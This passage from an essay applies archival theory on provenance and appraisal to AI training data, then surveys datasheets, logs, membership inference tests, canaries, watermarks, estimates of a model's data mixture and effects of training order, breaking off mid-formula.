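He also suggests that archivists may contribute more to a record than the people who wrote it, which is harder to believe. An archivist who catalogues the engineer's letter about the bridge as a routine complaint will mislead some readers. But the engineer's warning about the foundations is still in the letter, and anyone who opens the file can read it.

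### A sliver of a sliver of a sliver

In *Claiming Less, Delivering More*, a paper he gave in South Africa in 1997, Harris argues that even if archivists kept every record in the country, they would have only a sliver of a window into its experience. Researchers get "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver", because officials destroy many of those records, deliberately or by accident, and archivists then choose from what remains. South Africa's National Archives aimed at the time to keep 5% of public records.

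Between 1996 and 1998, Harris represented the National Archives in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's investigation of how the apartheid state, in its last years, had destroyed huge volumes of records to protect its secrets. In *The archival sliver*, he concedes that the influence of power on archives is most obvious in such extreme circumstances.

Harris's questions about ordinary files are more useful here. He asks whether officials put everything relevant on a government correspondence file. They may have placed related letters on other files, or kept them informally and thrown them away later. That weakens an inference that original order seemed to support. If the bridge file contains no reply to the engineer, the ministry may never have sent one, or the official may have kept it in a drawer. The gap is good evidence that no reply was sent only if the office normally filed its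 replies, which a researcher has to learn from another source.

Developers discard text on a similar scale. Olmo 3's cleaning kept about 4% of the web documents, and filters, rather than the removal of duplicates, account for 88% of the loss. Every filter applies somebody's judgement of which text is worth keeping. But developers can use software to log each document they discard, whereas the apartheid government had strong reasons not to keep such a list.

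Terry Cook's *Evidence, memory, identity, and community* (2013) traces how archivists' view of their job changed over this period. They first saw themselves as impartial guardians of evidence, then as the people who select what a society will remember, and later as mediators who help different groups find themselves in the record. Cook hoped they would next coach communities to keep their own archives. He was more optimistic than Harris, who treats the gaps as inevitable, but neither wanted archivists to stop documenting context. Harris calls disclosing context the heart of archival work and wants archivists to disclose their own choices as part of it.

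### Whose records get a provenance

Some archivists make the more political criticism that provenance favours institutions. New York Public Library's *Defining Archival Principles*, a guide to how the library arranges and describes its collections, accepts much of this. It says that provenance "inherently privileges those with the greatest financial means and power" because the idea developed around custody and ownership, and that it belongs to a tradition that has described marginalized communities poorly. The guide cites Jarrett Drake, who questioned the principle in 2016, and Dorothy Berry, who warns archivists against valuing the person who organized a collection over the people it is about.

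An abbey had clerks and storerooms, so it left a fonds. The tenants who farmed its land appear mostly in the abbey's rent books, so an archivist who follows de Wailly's rule perfectly will file the evidence of their lives under their landlord's name. Scott's series system helps a little because it lets a series have several creators, but the tenants still would not be listed among them, because they did not create the rent books.

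The charge is a reason to describe more people, but the library still keeps collections of different origins apart and tells its archivists to avoid any change they cannot undo. It is less strict about original order. Creators often rearrange their papers, and a dealer may have done so before a sale, so archivists should not assume that a collection arrives in an order anyone used.

Records of training data have the same bias. They tend to identify a dataset's compilers, as the dataset names in the Marin corpus do, and they name the people who wrote the text only if a compiler kept those names.

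### Training sets as informal archives

Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru brought this literature to machine learning in *Lessons from Archives* (2020). They argued that archivists had long faced questions of consent, privacy, representation and unequal power, and had built institutions and procedures for deciding what to collect and how to describe it. Machine learning researchers mostly took whatever data they could get. Jo and Gebru proposed that these researchers borrow from archivists, for instance by relying more on data that communities contribute themselves.

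*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the huge text collections used to train language models as informal archives. It compares filtering to appraisal, the archivist's assessment of whether a document is worth preserving. Archivists are supposed to write down the principles behind an appraisal, but most dataset creators publish little about how or why they chose their text. Computer programs apply most of these choices, which makes the choices look like technical settings.

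Desai and colleagues compare four well-known corpora. OpenAI made WebText for GPT-2. The Pile came from a volunteer effort that became the non-profit EleutherAI. More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries built ROOTS, which covers 59 languages. The Allen Institute for AI made Dolma, the forerunner of Olmo 3's corpus.

| Corpus | Test of quality | Toxic language | Personal details | Public documentation |
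|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 | Block list | Not addressed | List of the most common sites |
| The Pile | Standard clean-up tool for Common Crawl, no filter for other sources | Mostly documented and left in | Not specifically addressed; creators stress that the data were public | Description of each part, some code |
| ROOTS | Rules against repetition, spam and page code | Removed documents with many flagged terms | Removed email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Account of many decisions, search tool |
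| Dolma | Rules, some from earlier corpora | Separate filters for each source | Removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; takes removal requests | Account of many decisions, code |

The four teams were all trying to collect good English or multilingual text, but they disagreed about nearly everything in the table. OpenAI in effect let Reddit's voters do the appraisal, almost certainly without their knowledge. Other people rebuilt WebText as OpenWebText, and EleutherAI included that version in The Pile. A lineage record would show the text passing from one corpus to the next, but a reader could easily miss that the selection still reflected what does well on Reddit.

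Some filters also remove the writing of particular groups. C4, a corpus built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, excludes every document that contained any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that this filter left harmful text in and disproportionately removed text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in African American or Hispanic-aligned English. Desai and colleagues cite similar findings about quality filters, which often favor text that resembles Wikipedia and select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

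An engineer could object that archives and training sets serve different purposes. An archivist appraises documents for historians who have not yet asked their questions, and may destroy the ones he rejects. A developer wants a model that does well on certain tasks, and a rejected page normally stays on the web. Desai and colleagues partly agree, noting that datasets usually keep the text of a page without its images and so make poor web archives. But web pages change and disappear, so a training set may hold the only surviving copy. Building a model for certain tasks also involves a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the tasks.

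They want documentation to explain why text was chosen or excluded, as well as what the corpus contains. They also suggest asking the people affected to help define toxicity or quality, but warn that this can give more unpaid work to communities that already do plenty of it.

### Maemura's three lessons

Emily Maemura, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, asks in *Archives as Data and Data as Archives* how far the properties that set archives apart, such as authenticity and the relations between items, also apply to training datasets. In an article on archival provenance and AI, she examines how the Data Provenance Initiative, whose audits traced lost licences, writes about authenticity, evidence and creators. She finds that the Initiative mostly uses "authenticity" to mean a chain of custody, as a laboratory might, and "creators" to mean copyright holders. It hardly mentions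 the people who label data. She attributes this to the threat of lawsuits and regulation, which is more immediate than any ethical concern.

She draws three lessons from this. Evidence is always partial and political, so a training set is another of Harris's slivers. Developers should think of creators as more than rights holders. And a documentation standard will not solve the problem, because documentation only guides interpretation, which people still have to do. She would like AI developers to employ "data archivists" with the training and time to do that work.

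Her criticism of the Initiative is a little harsh, because its second audit also covered the terms of each dataset's sources and so looked beyond a single owner. But the audits support her third lesson. If the annotators had classed each dataset by its most recent licence rather than its strictest, some datasets would probably have changed category, and nothing in the data could show which rule was right. The audits' percentages depend partly on such choices, though Longpre and colleagues stated theirs openly.

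Maemura's second lesson draws on Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor (2016), who hold that archivists have responsibilities to four groups: the people who created a record, those it is about, those who use it, and the wider community its use affects. For Ana's post about burning fence posts, these would be Ana, anyone she mentions, the developers who train on her answer, and anyone later exposed to the smoke, but a licence field covers at most Ana.

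### Datasheets and tidy stories

The best-known documentation template for training data is the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) and named it after the sheets that come with electronic components. It lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance, including why the dataset was created and whether the people in it consented. Other templates have different emphases. The data statements that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, for example, describe the speakers whose language a dataset contains and the annotators who labelled it.

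Ideas from archives helped to shape these templates, and Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh thinks archives could learn from AI in return. She argues that AI documentation practices might help archives tell users how a collection came about as well as what it contains (summarized by Pejathaya, 2026, in *New Open-Access Article*). This fits what the critics asked for. Harris wanted archivists to say why they had kept one file and let related ones go, and a datasheet for a collection would have a space for the answer. Maemura and Helena Byrne of the British Library have already run a workshop, in 2023, on describing web archive collections with datasheets (listed in Maemura's CV, 2025).

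Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is much less hopeful about such documents, including the summaries that new disclosure laws require. People make datasets by trial and error, with many ad hoc decisions, and then write documentation that presents the process as clean and linear. Orr argues that knowing what a dataset contains tells readers little about why those contents were chosen, and that once the reasons are lost, readers can no longer see that anyone could have contested the choices.

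Suppose the team building the home-repair corpus first sets a minimum text length of twenty words and loses half the forum. They try five, and the next program crashes on the extra documents. It is late, so they settle on ten. Four months later somebody writes in the datasheet, "We removed texts of fewer than ten words, which contain little useful information." The sentence is accurate about the rule, and its writer may believe the reason. But a reader would take it for a considered policy and have no cause to ask whether the rule removed useful short texts, such as a seven-word warning that the wood has arsenic in it.

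Documentation written afterwards sometimes includes the kind of improvised decision that Orr expects to vanish. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they had borrowed another corpus to work out Olmo 3's mix of web topics. But a reader cannot tell how many such decisions they left out.

### Was this source included?

Even if every provenance record is partial, a partial record can still answer a narrow question. If a novelist wants to know whether her book was in a corpus, a genuine file list that includes it is enough. She does not need to know why the developers wanted novels, who scanned hers, or which social conditions made scanning seem acceptable.

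Incompleteness matters far more when the work someone is looking for is not on the list. OpenAI published a list of only the most common sites in WebText. A newspaper that finds itself there knows its articles were used, but the owner of a small blog that isn't listed learns almost nothing. EleutherAI described each part of The Pile, including Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. That description also had gaps, but it was enough to identify the books, and The Pile later went offline after a takedown notice over them. To show that something was absent, a developer needs a list that is complete for that kind of item, which requires much less than a complete provenance.

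Even the narrow question takes some interpretation. The corpus may contain the novel under a pirate's file name, three of its chapters on a fan site, or long quotations in reviews, and somebody has to decide whether any of these counts as "the book". Ana had the same trouble when her answer survived as another site's text. A full-text search, like the one offered for ROOTS, would find most of these copies, and people could then consult the passages as they argued about what to call them.

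Harris would probably accept this use of records. In the same paper as the slivers, he insists that surviving records play a fundamental role in documenting citizens' civic, legal and property rights. But in his own country, a title deed can establish who legally owns a farm without mentioning the people the state removed from it. The deed is good evidence of ownership because officials designed it for that purpose. Anyone with a different question needs other records, which may not have been kept. A training-data record built around licences will likewise be good evidence about licences but may not answer other questions.

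### What a log adds and still omits

Defenders of records can reasonably reply to Orr that a log is harder to tidy up than a datasheet. Software writes each entry when the step runs, as with the *SLAI T-Rex* manifests, before anyone knows whether the result will be embarrassing. A log can also keep the failed attempts, which a datasheet's author has little reason to mention. In the stove example, it would show three runs in one evening, with minimum lengths of twenty, five and ten words, and a crash after the second. Anyone who compared the log with the datasheet would start to doubt the datasheet's claim about useful information.

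The reply works only if the team keeps the logs of all three runs. Many teams would keep only the log of the version they released and delete the others to reduce clutter. The remaining record would then look much like the datasheet's simplified account, even though no one meant to deceive.

The log also wouldn't contain the reason. Three runs in an evening could equally be a careful experiment. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that has a place for reasons, with a named owner. A reason typed that night is probably better evidence than one written four months later, but it is still a person's account of their own conduct, written with the knowledge that colleagues may read it.

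The designers of a log also decide what it can contain. Suppose a language classifier fails to recognize a post in African American English as English, and the filter removes it and logs the reason as "not English". The entry correctly records the program's action but misdescribes the post. An investigator with enough entries and the original texts could discover the pattern, as happened with C4's word list, but only by checking whether the logged reasons were right.

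A log also records nothing from before the software starts running. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and Orr notes that outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. The log would have no entry, not even a rejection, for a small forum that nobody links to or for advice given over the phone.

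Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for another reason. They wanted dataset creators to think about the questions, preferably before collecting any data, and a program that fills in the fields would let them skip that step. A practical solution is for software to log the steps and people to write down the reasons, ideally on the same day.

Some gaps should probably stay. Hegarty (2022), writing about national web archives, argues that archivists should not treat every silence as a gap to fill, since people may have chosen to be absent. If Ana is embarrassed by her advice and asks the team to delete it, keeping her words in a log to prove the deletion would defeat the purpose. An identifier and a date would be enough proof, though nobody could then use that entry to work out what the corpus had lost.

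## Whether training data can be identified from a finished model

If the laboratory kept no file list, or refuses to show it, the novelist has only the finished model to help her find out whether her book was in the training data. A historian may ask a less specific question that is easier to answer, such as how much of the corpus was code and how much was web text.

### How a membership test works

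Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it is trained on, so the simplest test measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict. A model may have a low loss on a rental contract it has never seen, because such contracts are much alike, and a high loss on an experimental novel it was trained on. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, partly correct for this by giving a low loss more weight where the model was unsure what would come next. This improved average detection scores by at most 3.5%.

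A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, trains other models to find out how hard the text is:

1. Train many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of them will have trained on the text in question.
2. Measure the loss of every reference model on that text.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
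4. Measure the target's loss, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

In an invented example, loss on a text is normally distributed, with an average of 2.9 for models that trained on the text, an average of 3.0 for models that didn't, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. A loss of 2.9 is then e^½, or about 1.65, times as likely if the target model trained on the text as if it didn't. So a loss typical of models that trained on the text is only weak evidence that the target did.

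In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using over 20 billion tokens of web text, with 128 reference models for each attack. They mainly report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of training texts that a test catches against the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, as its threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

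For models trained on a single pass through a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated passes through the data raised it more, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

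For many individual texts, the verdict on whether the model had trained on them was close to random and could change if the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed. Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 had been in its training set, compared with about 500 expected from a random selection.

### What an alarm is worth

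Half the texts in that experiment were in the training set. The share is usually much lower when someone screens a large collection, so most of the texts the test flags can be false positives even if it misclassifies few texts overall.

Suppose a writers' association tests 10,000 texts, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 5% of the texts the developer used and 1% of the others. That gives 5 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 5% of the flags are correct. Before the test, the odds that the developer used a given text are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 5, the ratio of the two rates, which makes them 5 to 99.

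These invented rates are close to real ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, were unusually well placed to measure the real rates because the Allen Institute for AI had published the data, random seed and starting checkpoint for the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The team matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty. They tossed a coin to choose one document from each pair, put it into the training data in place of some of the original text, and held the other back. Then they reran the whole 50-billion-token stage. They used the institute's own model as the reference because it had been trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

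When a document new to the model was inserted once, it gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the gain averaged only about 2% per token and varied widely between documents. The AUC was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined score that allowed for noise caught 8.8%. At the 3.8% detection rate, a positive result would be correct 17% of the time if developers had used 5% of the tested texts, and less than 1% of the time if they had used 0.2%.

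No outsider would normally have such a good reference model, so the team also tried weaker ones:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same data in the same order, without the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |
| The institute's run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |

Without a reference model, the best score reached an AUC of 0.566. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect the use of a whole collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper can therefore detect the use of its archive much more reliably than a writer can detect the use of one article, provided the newspaper has comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use.

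That condition is easy to get wrong. Physics and mathematics papers that neither model had trained on became about 4% more probable per token after the rerun, apparently because the insertions included many other papers of the same kind. This is more than the roughly 2% a paper gained from being inserted itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

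Repetition makes a document easier to detect. The test detected about 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. A much-pirated bestseller should be easier to find than an obscure first novel. The test also detected 52% of short forum posts inserted only once, when the threshold was set using similar posts. Ana's advice about burning fence posts is therefore a fairly promising target, if someone can supply a nearly identical model trained without it and a stock of similar posts known to be absent from the training data.

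### Testing the tests

Researchers can measure how well a membership test works only on models whose training data they know. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 tests on a benchmark built from the open records of OLMo 2. The texts used in training and the unused texts were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest of the 18, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect, and detection became easier with model size only up to 13 billion parameters.

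This is better than the near-chance results that Banaei and colleagues got without reference models. Their results were probably weaker because they also matched their documents by difficulty, which removes much of what these tests measure. *CheckMIABench* (2026), which uses recorded training steps to separate texts used in training from unused ones, found no test significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

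Shi and colleagues also made a version of their benchmark in which the two groups of texts differed in other ways, and some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. Many early successes of membership inference came from comparisons like this, such as Wikipedia articles from before 2017 against articles from after 2023. A program can often tell those apart by their subjects and dates without using the model.

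The same doubt applies to tests of closed models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, present a method that needs only a model's written answers. They give the model the opening of a text, collect many continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation appears in them. On Wikipedia articles from the two periods, the AUC for versions of GPT-3.5 was up to 0.64, and newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test. The researchers acknowledge the difference in dates but use these articles because hardly any other benchmark exists for models with secret training data.

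### The unknown false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve this problem. Someone who accuses a developer of using a text has to show that the alarm would be unlikely if the developer had not used it. For a text x and training data D, the false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a model trained on D without x

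Here T is the score, such as the loss, and S is the range of scores for which the test flags a text as training data. The probability is taken over the randomness of training. Measuring it would require repeatedly retraining the model without the text in question, which is impossible for an outsider who does not know what else was in D. Investigators therefore measure how often the test flags other texts that they know were not in D. Zhang and colleagues object to each of the usual ways of choosing those texts.

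Texts written after the model's training ended differ in topic and style from earlier ones, as the Wikipedia articles do. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them covers only the last few weeks of data. The developer may also have stopped collecting from their source a year earlier, in which case none of the texts being compared could have been included.

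A third option is to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published work than to versions the author never published. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has a great deal about Harry Potter and nothing about Leo Osborne the wizard. Publishing a book changes the rest of the web, so a fair comparison would need a web in which the Leo Osborne version had been published. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarize a novel, which some authors have used as evidence against OpenAI, does not show that it trained on the novel itself.

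An outsider with the developer's data and recipe could estimate the false positive rate by training a reference model nearly as good as the ideal one, as the second row of the table above shows. But they could also just search the data for the book.

In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test a whole set of texts and limit the expected share of false accusations among those they identify as training data. For each text, they calculate how often texts known to be unseen would score as high, then choose a cutoff that keeps the expected share of errors below a fixed level. This guarantee requires unseen texts for comparison, and the method may identify few texts or none. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure, with the limit set at 5%, to pools in which half the documents were training data. They identified none of the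 4,832 inserted documents with their basic score and about 54 with their refined score.

### Tests that an owner can prepare

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and two of them require the owner to act before publication.

**Canaries** are random strings hidden in a text. A newspaper could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and place it in the web page's code, where readers will not see it. Later it measures the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives. If it concludes that the model was trained on the real number only when that number is among the k with the lowest loss out of N possible numbers, the false positive rate is at most k/N. This holds because at most k numbers can be in the top k, and the newspaper drew its number at random without reference to the model, so a model that never received the number has at most a k/N chance of ranking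 it there. To keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, the newspaper would require the real number to be in the top 1%.

This avoids retraining, but the newspaper has to convince a court that it drew the number at random and did not choose it after looking at the model. It needs a dated record of the draw, preferably held by someone else. The string also has to survive the developer's processing, and a program that extracts only the visible prose from a page would remove it.

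**Watermarks** spread the random signal through the wording. A program uses a secret seed to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then slightly favours green ones when it writes or rewrites the text. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. In one example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage had 28 green tokens when about 9 would be normal. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. The owner has to keep the seed, since nobody can count the green words without it.

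Detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the mark. That may suit a company that supplies a large part of a fine-tuning set, but a novel of 150,000 tokens would make up about 0.0000015% of a corpus of 10 trillion. A related method, SIGIL, detected marked data in 73.4% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% of the data marked. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) notes that the ratio of these rates, 73.4, is well above the 10 that forensic statisticians often call strong evidence. But by the earlier arithmetic, a judge who began with a 1% suspicion should end up at about 43% after a positive result.

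**Verbatim extraction** needs no preparation. If a model continues the opening of an article with the exact next fifty tokens, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of the fifty tokens had only two plausible choices, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and an investigator who tried a thousand prompts would have about a one in a trillion chance of a false match. This calculation wrongly treats all continuations as equally likely, but the margin is large.

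The owner still needs an authentic copy to compare with the output, and many training texts will never come out word for word. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their membership test had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed extraction is therefore no sign that the developer left a book out of the training data.

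A novelist who published her book years ago without a canary or a watermark can show that a model was trained on it only if the model reproduces its text. Otherwise, she has to ask for the developer's records.

### Near-copies

Every test so far treats a text as either in the training data or not. But web text is full of near-copies. In the home-repair corpus, for example, only another site's copy of Ana's answer survived. A membership test on the original would probably come back positive. That would be a false positive if the question is whether the original page was in the corpus, but not if the question is whether the model was trained on essentially the same text.

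Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, warned that tests mistake examples close to the training data for the training examples themselves. They imagined a court case in which the accused company uses those mistakes to discredit the investigator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the problem in language models. They fine-tuned copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on news articles, separately varying whether the data included the exact article and whether it included a near-copy.

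The test's threshold was set in the usual way, for a false positive rate of 1%, using articles with neither the original nor a near-copy in the training data. When the data contained only a near-copy of an article, the test wrongly flagged the original as present 99.7% of the time. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia text, the rate was 81%. Articles without near-copies still produced about the expected number of false positives, so the threshold did not cause these errors.

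If a share π of the absent texts have near-copies in the training data, the overall false positive rate is

(1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%

With one absent text in ten, this comes to about 11%, and the test's nominal 1% is badly misleading. After the researchers removed articles whose wording overlapped by more than 80% and retrained, the remaining near-copies still caused false alarms in 92% to 99% of cases, against a nominal rate of 5%. With paraphrases, the false alarm rate fell to 10%.

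The exact text did leave some trace of its own. When a near-copy was always present, the AUC for detecting the exact article was 0.75. To use that trace, an investigator has to train the reference models on the near-copies. For articles with eight near-copies, the false positive rate was 70% when the investigator knew one of them, and fell to about the intended 5% only when the investigator knew four. Finding all the near-copies on the open web would be much harder than in an experiment.

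These models were fine-tuned on the articles and gave unusually strong signals, so the rates may not carry over to a text that appeared once in a large model's pretraining data, but the ambiguity would remain. Liu and colleagues could tell very reliably whether any near-copy was in the data, with an AUC of 0.98, and they recommend that investigators report only this when they cannot rule out near-copies. That may be enough for Ana, since the words are hers on either site, but not for someone who needs to know which site the developer copied, under which terms, or whether the developer honoured a request to delete the original. The model's loss is the same for two identical texts, even if their provenance differs. For such questions, Liu and colleagues recommend records outside the model, such as signed manifests, access logs or the training set itself.

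### Estimating the mixture

A historian has a better chance of estimating how much of a corpus was code, because the estimate can draw on thousands of passages of the model's writing. Mansour and Heckel (2024) began with the datasets themselves in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. Although C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and went through similar cleaning, a small language model trained to tell them apart matched 74.8% of passages to the right dataset, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it scored 88%, while two machine learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 63%.

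The differences, which Mansour and Heckel call fingerprints, come from the way each team processed the text. For example, the extraction program used for the DCLM-Baseline corpus often put blank lines between sentences. The corpora also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. When the researchers had another model rewrite the passages without unnecessary formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 66%, still above chance.

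The patterns that distinguish datasets also appear in the output of models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each trained on a different dataset, and had each generate text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets traced 89.15% of this text to the correct dataset, nearly matching its 89.76% accuracy on the datasets themselves.

Counting the passages that the classifier assigned to each source gave an estimate of the mixture. In tests on two models of 1.3 billion parameters with known mixtures of sources such as books, code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. One model was trained on four sources, and the classifier had seven possible sources to assign passages to. It assigned almost nothing to two of the three absent sources. The third, C4, received some of the share that belonged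 to Common Crawl, because C4 is part of Common Crawl.

Classification errors also make the estimated shares closer to each other than the true ones. If a model writes 70% in the style of source A and 30% in the style of B, and the classifier mislabels a tenth of each, the estimates will be 66% and 34%. Somebody with the original datasets can measure the error rate and correct for it, as long as the rate is the same for the model's writing. Mansour and Heckel also warn that the method fails for datasets that combine the same sources in different proportions, since a passage then fits either one.

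Chatbots are harder to sample because they respond to a single-token prompt with an offer of help. Mansour and Heckel instead compared how chatbots answered a standard set of questions. Their classifier could tell most pairs apart but was wrong 48.7% of the time on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to those questions. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on such answers, its writing became harder to distinguish from GPT-4o's. But a stronger classifier cut the error on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to 30%, and similar training data from elsewhere could also make two models write alike, so the evidence justifies further investigation but doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained on GPT-4o's answers.

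All these estimates require the candidate datasets, which are available here because their makers published them. If a laboratory had trained on a private collection of novels, the classifier would have no category for it and would probably count the resulting prose under "books".

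## Whether the order of training matters and leaves a trace in the model

Archivists preserve the order of a file because somebody put the papers in that order while using them. They would have no reason to preserve the order of the bridge file if a clerk had dropped it and picked up the sheets in any order. A list of the sequences in a training run looks much like a record of that accident, because developers deliberately shuffle their training data at random. The 20-gigabyte list would still be worth keeping if the order affected what the model learned, or if somebody could later use it as evidence.

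### Counting memorized sequences

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Pythia*, using EleutherAI's models of the same name. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, and published a program that reproduces the contents of every batch. Several of them expected a model to memorize more of the text it received late in training, because it would have had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge.

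They gave the finished model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Then they counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512. If a sequence is equally likely to be memorized wherever it falls in the run, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

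Here λ is the average number of memorized sequences per batch, and P(k) is the share of batches with exactly k. If λ were 5, for example, about 0.7% of batches would have no memorized sequences and 17.5% would have five. The variance, which measures how widely the counts spread, would also be 5. If position mattered, and batches in the first half of training averaged 3 while those in the second half averaged 7, the overall average would still be 5 but the variance would be 9. More batches would have very low or very high counts than if position had no effect.

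The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, and that a developer could not protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or end of the run. They still suggested putting it at the start, so that the developer could notice any memorization early.

However, this test can't detect a gradual effect. It pools all the batches, so a drift over the run shows up only as extra variance. If the average in the invented case rose steadily from 4.95 in the first batch to 5.05 in the last, the variance would rise from 5 to about 5.0008, too small a change to see on a plot.

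### Putting the same text in different quarters of the run

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, got nearly the opposite result with texts they inserted themselves. They added book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions to a 100-billion-token corpus, some once and others up to 256 times, and trained one-billion-parameter models. Six of the models received the insertions during only one half or one quarter of training.

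When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Checkpoints saved during training showed that a model could forget the texts once it stopped receiving them. A model that received the insertions only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, which Biderman and colleagues had said would not work.

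The two results are compatible if most of the text a model memorizes from an ordinary corpus is repeated or easy to predict. A standard software licence appears all over the web, so it hardly matters where one copy falls in the training order, because others will follow. Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched their inserted texts from the rest of the corpus and confined every repetition to one part of the run. Their causal evidence is stronger because they chose at random which texts to insert and how often.

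The order of training also affects whether a membership test can detect the novelist's book. If a developer used the book once, near the start, the model probably retains less of it than if the book had come last. A negative result is even weaker evidence for someone who doesn't know when the developer would have used the book.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model on condition that anyone who builds on it says so, as Meta does when it requires products that use its models to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the laboratory could use its record of training order to test a company's chatbot that it suspects is a fine-tuned copy. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment with new writing over erased text, because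 later training examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

The test goes like this:

1. The laboratory draws a random sample of sequences from its training data and looks up the step at which its own model received each one.
2. It measures the log-likelihood of each sequence under the company's model, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text.
3. It subtracts the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
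4. It ranks the sequences by this difference and by training step, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
5. It converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the company's model had nothing to do with the laboratory's training run.

In symbols, the statistic is

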